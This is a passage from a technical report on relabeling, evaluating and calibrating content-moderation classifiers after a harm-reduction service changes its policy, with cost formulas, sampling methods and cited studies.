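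The method cannot catch errors that the labeling model makes under both wordings. If the model treats every question about dosage as harmful, it may flag all 6,000 safer-use questions under both. Even if it labels everything else correctly, 6,000 of its 10,000 flags under each wording would be wrong, but the F1 between the two sets of labels would be 1.

A single F1 can also hide disagreement about a rare clause. Suppose both wordings flag all 3,000 requests for sellers, but one flags all 1,000 false cures and the other only 500. The overall F1 is 0.93, which passes, but the F1 for false cures alone is 0.67. The service should therefore calculate F1 separately for each clause.

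Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found an error that persists after rewording. Among news comments that crowd workers considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "You're lecturing a fence post" toxic, but not "They're lecturing a fence post".

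Replies deeper in a thread address people more often, so this bias made toxicity seem to rise with depth. Restating the definitions in the third person left the false rise about the same, and telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made it larger. In conversations with chatbots, Haiku did not flag harmless messages with "you" more often overall, so the service might not have this bias. But it could have a similar one about drug names, which Binocular Labeling would not reveal.

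Comparing two models instead of two wordings would expose more errors, but it would miss those the models share, such as flagging "you" too often, which all seven language models in Yue's study did. Comparing models would also take much more reading. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models disagreed on 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a safety data set. At that rate, the service would have 10,000 to 20,000 mismatches to review, which is about as many messages as selective relabeling requires, or more.

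### Training small classifiers on machine labels

On average, machine labels can come close to human ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels posts using an expert-reviewed policy description. On expert-labeled test items, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human moderators' and its F1 within about 0.5%, in relative terms. However, the system is used to measure how common violations are. In training data, even a small average error can be a problem if the errors follow a pattern that a classifier can learn.

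Hakimi and colleagues tested such training directly. They built classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, using labels from either crowd workers or GPT-5.2. Both answered the same two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. The table gives macro-F1 on comments that several people labeled.

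| Small classifier | 3,800 human labels (316 dollars) | 3,800 machine labels (4 dollars) | 24,774 machine labels (28 dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

With equal numbers of labels, the classifiers did about as well with human labels as with machine labels, except for ModernGBERT, which did better with machine labels. Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger machine-labeled set than with the human labels. The human labels were at a disadvantage because only one crowd worker had judged each training comment, while the test used majority votes.

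When GPT-5.2 judged comments with a single question, it labeled 62% of those about welfare and economic competition as hostile. Splitting the task into two questions lowered the share to 34%, almost the same as the crowd workers'. The split did not help with comments about border control, where every version of the language models flagged at least 45 percentage points more comments than people did. Models could also over-flag the service's safer-use questions, which sound harmful too.

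Classifiers trained on machine labels were also more confident when they were wrong. When they were trained on GPT-5.2's labels, 11–30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2–14% for human labels. A deployer that sends only uncertain items to reviewers would therefore catch fewer of these classifiers' errors.

Some developers combine several labelers. The developers of *LionGuard 2* (2025), a small multilingual moderation classifier, compared six language models with six human annotators, then had the three models that agreed most with the humans label every training example. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends each item to a fast model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain its label is. This cut annotation costs by 78.5% while keeping the overall error below a chosen limit. However, a limit on overall error would not prevent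 frequent errors on a clause as rare as the one on false cures.

A few hundred expert labels may also be more useful than a large set of careless ones. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), Krause and Chang of Google Ads had a language model label ads from a written description. They then looked for similar ads with opposite labels and asked experts to judge those. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

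A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with experts more after training on a few hundred expert labels than after training on about 100,000 crowd labels. On one task, about 400 expert labels gave a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.36 for the crowd labels. On another, about 250 expert labels gave 0.38, compared with 0.23. A model with 1.8 billion parameters gained almost nothing from the expert labels. Some of the larger model's gain may come from the mix of examples, since about 40% of the expert-labeled advertisements were violations, compared with 5% of the others.

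### Disagreement as a ceiling

Krause and Chang treat the experts' agreement with one another, a kappa of 0.81 on one task and 0.78 on the other, as the ceiling for their models. A classifier gives one answer per item, so it cannot agree with everyone when annotators disagree. Let $p_x$ be the share of careful annotators who would call item $x$ harmful. The highest possible agreement with a randomly chosen annotator is

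$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(p_x,\, 1 - p_x)\big].$$

Suppose annotators are unanimous on 80% of messages and split 70 to 30 on the rest. A classifier that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a randomly chosen annotator on 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94% of messages, and no classifier can do better.

Two random annotators agree less often, on 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.7² + 0.3²) = 91.6% of messages, so agreement between pairs understates the ceiling. *ToxiFrench* (2025) treats the roughly 90% agreement between two annotators as an upper limit for any toxicity classifier on its data, but the real limit is probably somewhat higher. Hakimi and colleagues found a similar gap. An outside expert agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47). *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) adds that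 the estimated ceiling depends heavily on how it is estimated, so a deployer should treat it as a range.

More labels do not raise the maximum accuracy a classifier can reach if the policy itself is unclear. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. The researchers tried three ways of training on the conflicting labels, and none recovered the accuracy lost on these posts. In 73% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels, they had highlighted largely the same words as their reason. They seem to have noticed the same evidence but disagreed about whether it was enough to make the post hateful.

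The service's new policy has a gap of this kind. "Where can I buy MDMA that isn't cut with anything?" is both a request for a seller and a question about safer use. If annotators split evenly on such messages, no classifier can agree with them more than half the time. The service should first add a sentence to the policy, for example that any request for a source is harmful even if the user cites safety.

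A small pilot can reveal such gaps. Having three people label 200 messages would cost about $50, while relabeling the 12,000 messages a second time would cost about $1,000. Hakimi and colleagues used a pilot this way. With a single question, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.175. After they split the question in two, agreement was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure.

### A break-even rule

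Even with a clear policy, relabeling has to compete with an option that needs no new training labels, which is to have a large policy-reading model check every message. Relabeling costs more at the start, but the small classifier it produces is much cheaper to run. Suppose the deployer buys $n$ labels at a price $c$ and spends $T$ on training. Let $q_{\text{large}}$ and $q_{\text{small}}$ be the two models' costs per message, $e_{\text{large}}$ and $e_{\text{small}}$ their error rates, and $k$ the average cost of an error. The total costs are equal after

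$$V^* = \frac{nc + T}{(q_{\text{large}} - q_{\text{small}}) + k\,(e_{\text{large}} - e_{\text{small}})}$$

messages. Relabeling pays off if the deployer expects to screen more messages than this before the policy changes again. If the denominator is zero or negative, it never does.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) reports running costs at January 2026 prices. Small fine-tuned models cost $5 to $33 per million texts, and large language models cost $192 to $2,702. For short texts, the small model BERT cost about $8 per million. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, GPT-4o would cost $2,635 per million messages if each call included a 1,000-token policy, a 50-token message and a one-token answer.

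The table uses these prices and 8.3 cents for a human label. It assumes equal error rates and leaves out training and staff costs.

| Procedure | Labels | Cost (dollars) | Break-even volume (messages) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People relabel everything | 100,000 | 8,300 | 3.2 million |
| People relabel what the edit could affect | 12,000 | 996 | 379,000 |
| GPT-4o relabels everything | 100,000 | 264 | 100,000 |

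At 10,000 messages a day, selective relabeling would pay for itself in 38 days and full relabeling in more than ten months. A service that revises its policy every month would therefore do better with the large model.

With machine labels, the break-even volume is close to the size of the archive at almost any price, because labeling an old message costs the same as screening a new one. With human labels, the break-even volume depends more on the large model's price. If a cheaper model or reuse of the stored policy text cut that price to a tenth, selective relabeling would break even only after about 3.9 million messages. Machine labels can still be expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimated that labeling an entire web data set with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about 46 million dollars, so it labeled part of the data set and trained classifiers on that part.

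Error rates can matter more than any of these prices. If each error costs as much as one human label, one extra percentage point of errors from the small classifier raises the break-even volume for selective relabeling from 379,000 to 554,000. With 3.2 extra points, the small classifier never breaks even. But it could instead be more accurate than the large model. On Valdes Gonzalez's four tasks, none of them about safety, the best small model ranged from 1.6 F1 points behind the best large one to 3.3 points ahead. OpenAI has also said that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat its policy-reading models.

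A missed false cure costs the service far more than a label. If the 200 that the search did not find all use the same phrase, the classifier may miss two false cures in every 1,000 messages. Even at one dollar per miss, this raises the break-even volume to about 1.6 million messages. Spending another 249 dollars on the second search would halve the misses and lower the break-even volume to about 765,000.

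## How can a deployer check the result with few labels?

A deployer can sometimes adapt a classifier without new training labels, for example by giving a policy-reading model the text of the new policy. But someone who knows that policy still has to label some messages to test how well the model follows it, because the deployer can't tell from unlabeled traffic whether the verdicts are right.

A second language model can't fully replace that person. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety and found that they rarely changed their judgments when the definition of safety differed from their own. A judge that uses the classifier's old definition of harm will approve the mistakes the classifier makes by still following that definition.

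### The size of a random sample

To estimate recall $r$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, the deployer needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

harmful items. For a recall of 80% and a margin of 10 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or 62. Harmless items don't count towards the 62, because recall depends only on harmful ones. At the harm-reduction service, 4% of messages are harmful under the new policy, so it would have to label about 1,550 random messages to find 62. At 30 seconds each, that takes 13 hours. Measuring recall on false cures alone, which make up 1% of traffic, would take 6,200 messages and 52 hours.

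The formula slightly understates the margin of error when recall is high. For 100 harmful items and a recall of 85%, it gives a margin of 7 percentage points, while *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives 8.5.

Precision takes fewer labels to measure than recall, because the deployer only has to label messages that the classifier flagged. But a classifier with good precision can still have poor recall. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), Bluesky's service is usually right when it labels a post but misses most harmful posts.

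### Sampling where two models disagree

The service needs fewer labels if it runs both the old guard model and the new policy-reading model on its traffic, groups messages by the two verdicts, and labels a larger share of some groups than others. Each label has a weight $w_i$, which is one divided by the probability of sampling that message. If the service labels 100 of 3,000 messages in a group, each label represents 30 messages.

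Let $f_i = 1$ if the classifier under test flags message $i$, and $y_i = 1$ if the person labels it harmful. The weighted estimates are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i f_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i y_i}.$$

Suppose the service samples 1,000 out of 100,000 messages to test the policy-reading model.

| Flagged by | Messages | Labeled | Weight | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
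|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both models | 3,000 | 100 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| Old model only | 6,000 | 200 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Policy-reading model only | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 70 | 700 |
| Neither model | 90,000 | 600 | 150 | 2 | 300 |

The policy-reading model flags 4,000 messages, of which an estimated 3,400 are harmful, so its precision is 85%. An estimated 4,000 messages are harmful in total, so its recall is also 85%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 93% (160 out of 172), because the sample contains too few of the messages that both models let through.

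The margin of error is about 5 points for precision and 10 for recall. A random sample of 1,000 would give a margin of about 11 points for each. This method, called stratified sampling, therefore narrows the margin for precision much more than the margin for recall. Most of the uncertainty about recall comes from the 90,000 messages that neither model flagged. If the annotators had found four harmful messages there instead of two, the estimated recall would have been 79%.

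Annotators' mistakes also matter most in this group. If they wrongly marked 1% of its harmless messages as harmful, they would add about 900 imaginary misses to the 300 real ones. A second annotator should check every message in the group that the first labels harmful.

Splitting the messages further can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose 3,000 of the 90,000 messages mention treatment or recovery, and these include 270 of the 300 missed false cures. Using 200 of the 600 labels on these 3,000 messages and 400 on the rest would cut the margin of error for recall from 10 points to about 6, according to the usual formula. However, the 400 labeled messages will probably include no harmful ones, and the formula then counts all 87,000 messages in that group as harmless.

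Neyman allocation is the classical rule for dividing a fixed number of labels among groups to estimate prevalence. It makes the sample from group $h$ proportional to $N_h S_h$, where $N_h$ is the group's size and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of its labels, which is largest when half of its messages are harmful. In the table's example, the rule would assign 661 of the 1,000 labels to the largest group, the messages that neither model flagged. It would still label a larger share of the disagreements than of that group.

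The deployer doesn't know $S_h$ in advance, and estimating it from a model's confidence is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared ways of choosing which AI outputs people should judge. Across 19 question-answering systems, allocating labels by a model's apparent uncertainty reduced the mean squared error by as much as 49.5% or increased it by as much as 71.7%. In the worst case, the model was almost certain that one group of answers was correct, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, although people rejected 23% of the answers. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with groups based on the model's scores and sampling each in proportion to its size.

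Other studies show large savings in labels for rare classes. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, compared with random sampling. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) estimated the F1 of image classifiers with as few as 100 labels, up to ten times fewer than competing methods needed. But it sampled only the highest-scoring images, assuming that these include nearly all positives. That assumption can fail badly after a policy change. A classifier that has not learned to recognize false cures will give them low scores, so this method would rarely sample them.

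*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this problem by adding a small constant to each item's risk score, so that every item can enter the sample. Sampling by risk multiplied the share of violations in the samples by 6 to 11. In a simulation, a moderate preference for risky items narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but an extreme preference made it wider than having no preference, because a few low-risk items then carried very large weights.

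### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to reduce human labeling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with a model's labels on a large set of $N$ items and use $n$ human labels to correct the model's average error:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big).$$

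The first sum runs over the large set and the second over a separate random sample with human labels. Suppose the policy-reading model flags 4.0% of 100,000 messages. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 46 and people mark 45 as harmful. The model overestimates prevalence in the sample by 0.1 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 3.9%. The human labels alone would give 4.5%, because the sample happened to contain more harmful messages than usual.

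With a very large $N$, the method needs fewer human labels only if $f - y$ varies less than $y$ does. With the error rates in the table, the policy-reading model would reduce the number needed to estimate prevalence by 69%. Machine labels that follow the wrong policy can increase that number. The old guard model would increase it by 76%, because it makes 7,000 errors and there are only 4,000 harmful messages.

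A later version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the machine labels by a coefficient that shrinks when those labels are uninformative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between machine and human labels. In the same example, the reduction is 71% for the policy-reading model and 22% for the old one.

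These savings assume that the deployer knows the best coefficient, but the deployer has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. *PPI++* describes the method as essentially never worse than using human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can be worse when labels are few. For the method to beat human labels alone on normally distributed data, the correlation must exceed $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 102. The paper also finds that the usual implementation tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

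Prediction-powered inference adds little when the deployer has already stratified the sample by the same model's verdicts. Within each group, the model gives every message the same label, so there is nothing left to correct. Liu, Zou and colleagues used detailed scores, but after they divided the items into ten score groups, the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. The method also does not solve the problem of recall, because the two models' verdicts contain no information about which of the 90,000 unflagged messages are false cures.

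### Why enriched test sets overstate precision

Deployers often build test sets in which half of the items are harmful. Such a set can measure recall and the false positive rate if its harmful and harmless items each resemble those in live traffic. Its precision is misleading, because precision depends on prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false positive rate}}.$$

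The policy-reading model in the example has a recall of 85% and wrongly flags 600 of 96,000 harmless messages, a false positive rate of 0.625%. Its precision is 85% on the service's real traffic, where 4% of messages are harmful, but would be 99.3% on a test set that is half harmful.

Prevalence can even change which classifier looks better. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, a combination of detectors looked better than a single one until the researchers recalculated precision for a prevalence of 1%. Precision was then 13% for the combination and 57% for the single detector. Deployers seldom know their exact prevalence, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values.

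Measured precision also depends on which harmless items are in the test set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calculated that, at a prevalence of 2%, one detector's precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless records and 3.9% with only difficult ones. A test set of difficult harmless items is useful for finding errors, but the service should estimate precision from random or correctly weighted traffic.

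### Setting the threshold

If a classifier gives a score, the deployer can use the weighted labels to compare thresholds. At each one, it calculates precision and recall and then chooses the best trade-off. Suppose a miss costs $\lambda$ times as much as a false flag. For a message with probability $p$ of being harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of $\lambda p$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$. Flagging is cheaper when

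$$p > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 9%. This works only if the scores are calibrated to the new policy.

Guard models are often poorly calibrated even for familiar definitions of harm. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 data sets. On users' prompts, WildGuard had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy, 14.4 percentage points, but its gap ranged from 4.4 to 33.8 points across data sets. Most of its verdicts had a confidence above 90%.

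A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number, the temperature. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. When Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted the temperature on one data set and used it on the others, WildGuard's average gap fell only to 14.0 points. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted it on half of a pooled collection and tested it on the other half, and the gap for six general-purpose models shrank by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The two studies used different models, but their results suggest that a deployer should calibrate on its own traffic.

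Temperature scaling keeps the ranking of messages and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot add an exception to a policy or correct for a change in prevalence.

The choice of classifier also depends on how serious each kind of error is. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2 missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones, while the larger Qwen2.5 model missed 9% and flagged 19%. If 4% of messages are harmful, OLMo-2 would make about 94 false flags and 22 misses per 1,000 messages, while Qwen2.5 would make about 179 false flags and 3 or 4 misses. OLMo-2 is the better choice if both errors are equally serious, but Qwen2.5 is better if a miss is ten times as serious as a false flag.

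When a threshold is chosen from few labels, its true recall is uncertain. Suppose the service has a random sample of 62 harmful messages and picks the threshold that catches 50 of them, or about 80%. The true recall could be anywhere from about 69% to 88%. To be about 95% sure of a recall of at least 80%, the service should choose a threshold that catches 55 of the 62. In the study of hijacked agents, a threshold intended to give one detector 80% recall gave only 68% on the test data. The service should therefore test the threshold on labels it did not use to choose it.

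### A minimal test set

A traffic sample measures average performance but may contain few messages that test a particular clause. The service therefore needs a second, smaller set with examples of every edited clause, borderline cases on both sides of each edit, and examples of unchanged rules.

| Group | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the new exception | "How long should I wait before a second pill?" | allow |
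| Just outside the exception | "Who sells pills that are safe to take twice in one night?" | flag |
| Inside the new ban | "This powder ends opioid addiction overnight. Order now." | flag |
| Just outside the ban | "My cousin bought a powder that's meant to end addiction. Is it a scam?" | allow |
| Unchanged and harmful | A request for a heroin dealer | flag |
| Unchanged and benign | A question about the clinic's opening hours | allow |

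The last two groups catch regressions, meaning new errors on messages that the old classifier handled correctly. The service can take both groups from an existing test set, since their labels are still valid. It can also run the edited items with the old policy text to check that the verdicts change with the policy.

Public test sets can't replace the near misses. XSTest, for example, includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that a guard model called Arbiter wrongly flagged only 4.8% of these prompts. But they are harmless under almost any policy, so a model can classify them correctly without being able to apply the service's exception.

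The earlier traffic sample can supply some of the items for this set. But 70 of its 72 false cures came from messages that the policy-reading model had flagged, so the service can't use those 70 to measure how often the model misses false cures. The service also needs false cures that it found independently of the model, for example through keyword searches or users' reports, or that its staff wrote.

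Even a perfect result on a small group leaves room for errors. If a model fails on a share $p$ of such messages, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The true failure rate could still be as high as 5% after no failures in 60 messages, or 1% after none in 300.

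A false-flag rate of 1% matters a great deal for common messages. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the service's benign messages, it would make 9 false flags per 1,000 messages, and precision would be only 82% even with no other errors. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a deployer needs to check about 3,000 benign messages and find no false flags.

The rule also applies to the 87,000 unflagged messages that don't mention treatment or recovery. If a deployer labels 400 of them and finds no harmful messages, as many as 650 harmful ones could remain. Recall could then be as low as 74%, although the estimate from the sample would be about 86%.

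The 95% confidence applies to one group at a time. For 95% confidence that all six limits hold, the service should use about 4.8/$n$, or 8% for groups of 60. The rule also assumes random samples. If staff write the messages, the limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of messages they tend to write.

After launch, a deployer can also check the classifier against users' appeals, without drawing a new sample. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison of Meta, 2026) points out that every flag the deployer reverses on appeal is evidence of an error. If the service aims for 85% precision and reverses 800 of 4,000 flags, at least 20% of its flags were wrong and it has missed its target, unless more than a quarter of the reversals were unjustified or had some other cause, such as new evidence. This is true even if the users who appeal are unrepresentative, provided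 the reversals concern those same 4,000 flags and staff apply the same policy. Similarly, confirmed reports of harmful messages that the classifier let through give a minimum number of misses. A low number of appeals or reports doesn't prove that the classifier is accurate, because most users may never complain.
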